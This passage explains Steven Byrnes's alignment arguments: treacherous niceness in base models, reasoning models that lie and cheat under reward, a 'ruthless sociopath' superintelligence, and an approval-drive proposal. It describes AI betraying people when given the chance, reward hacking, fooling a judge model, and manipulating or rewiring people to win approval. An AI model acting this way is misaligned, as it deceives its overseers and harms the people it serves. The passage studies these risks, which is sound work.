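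Byrnes agrees that imitation makes today's language models safer, but he expects the benefit to shrink. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he divides a base model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that turns into betrayal when an opportunity comes, and everything else, such as grumpy or incoherent answers. He argues that the first kind is much more common than the second because the nice behaviour in human text mostly stays nice.

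Suppose the shares are 57% lasting niceness, 3% treacherous niceness and 40% grumpy or incoherent behaviour (the figures are invented). Developers then reward answers that people like. This removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour, but it can't separate the two kinds of niceness, because they look the same until there is an opportunity for treachery. Lasting niceness rises to about 95% and treacherous niceness to about 5%, so the ratio between them is still 19 to 1.

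Further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for succeeding, however it does so. Byrnes expects this to increase the share of treacherous behavior. As evidence, he cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He concedes that some of this behavior came from faulty training tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and that developers can fix these tasks. He doesn't know whether they can avoid the problem entirely.

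The formula for the best policy supports part of this, since a model moves further from its human-like base as rewards grow relative to β. The direction it moves in depends on what is rewarded. A reward for making money might favour betrayal, but a reward for correct proofs checked by a program need not. Byrnes calls his diagram oversimplified. The treacherous share is also very hard to measure, because by definition it looks like niceness until it is too late.

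He is more worried about a future kind of AI that would learn the way he thinks the brain does, by reinforcement learning and without being trained directly to reproduce human text. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he says that such a system would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefited it. It could watch people being kind and learn a lot about kindness without wanting to be kind.

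Some critics think Byrnes underestimates imitation. People invent things and pursue long-term plans without being ruthless, so a system that imitated them well enough might learn to do the same. Byrnes replies that language models can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a subject, but not the process by which they learn. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand people studying a branch of mathematics would learn the mathematics and the usual misunderstandings, but not how to invent a new branch. A system that invented one field after another would need some other way to tell good ideas from bad, such as testing whether they work. Over time, what it learned this way would far outweigh what it had learned from people.

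Other critics suggest that developers could keep training a model's character while it learns. Byrnes objects that such training works because, in human text, people who say they will be honest usually are. That connection becomes less reliable as the model moves further from human text. Developers could have a second, fixed model judge the learner's character, but a capable learner might find ways to fool the judge.

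Nobody has built a system that invents whole fields unaided, so it is hard to say who is right. People also learn by seeing what works, and most keep their values as they do. Byrnes would say this is because of innate social drives, and he wants to find out whether engineers could build similar drives into AI.

### Building in a wish for approval

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes focuses on two of these drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" is the special case in which the friend is thinking about you, so you want people you like and admire to think well of you. People also have drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to provoke enemies, which he would leave out.

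Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a powerful system, because the most efficient way to make everyone feel good might be to strap them to tables and give them heroin. The desire for approval is supposed to counteract this, because most people would disapprove. Byrnes argues that in humans this desire also leads to pride. People imagine what their friends and heroes would think of them, so they often follow a norm even when nobody is watching. He thinks a robot whose owner pressed a reward button whenever it followed a rule would learn only to want its owner to notice it following rules.

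Under this approach, the system would adopt people's norms because it admired those people and wanted their approval, much as Byrnes thinks a child copies a mother she likes. The reward function would not measure resemblance, unlike in the proposal to reward agents for copying each other. The system would also have a reason to be selective about whom it copies, since it would care more about some people's approval than others'.

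Byrnes lists several ways the plan could fail. One is that the system may misjudge which things deserve sympathy. If it leaves out humans, it may treat them as most people treat bacteria. If it includes teddy bears, it may spend resources on them that humans need. People seem to solve this problem partly through innate responses to faces, voices and touch, but they still disagree about whether flies deserve sympathy.

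The desire for approval may also keep people honest only because they might get caught. Byrnes says that when he feels tempted to lie, he pictures somebody finding out. A superintelligence might be able to lie with no chance of getting caught. It could also get approval by manipulating people, or by altering their brains so that they adored it. Some of his readers similarly worry that a system could change itself to feel approved of no matter what it did.

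Byrnes presents both sides as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist points out that people can care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character, so wanting its approval gives no reason to manipulate anyone. The pessimist answers that pride in imagined approval may not last without occasional real approval and disapproval, and that people with unchecked power often start behaving badly. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he held great power in Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee still had to deal with colleagues, voters and foreign governments, so his example can't show what a system would do if nobody could stop it.
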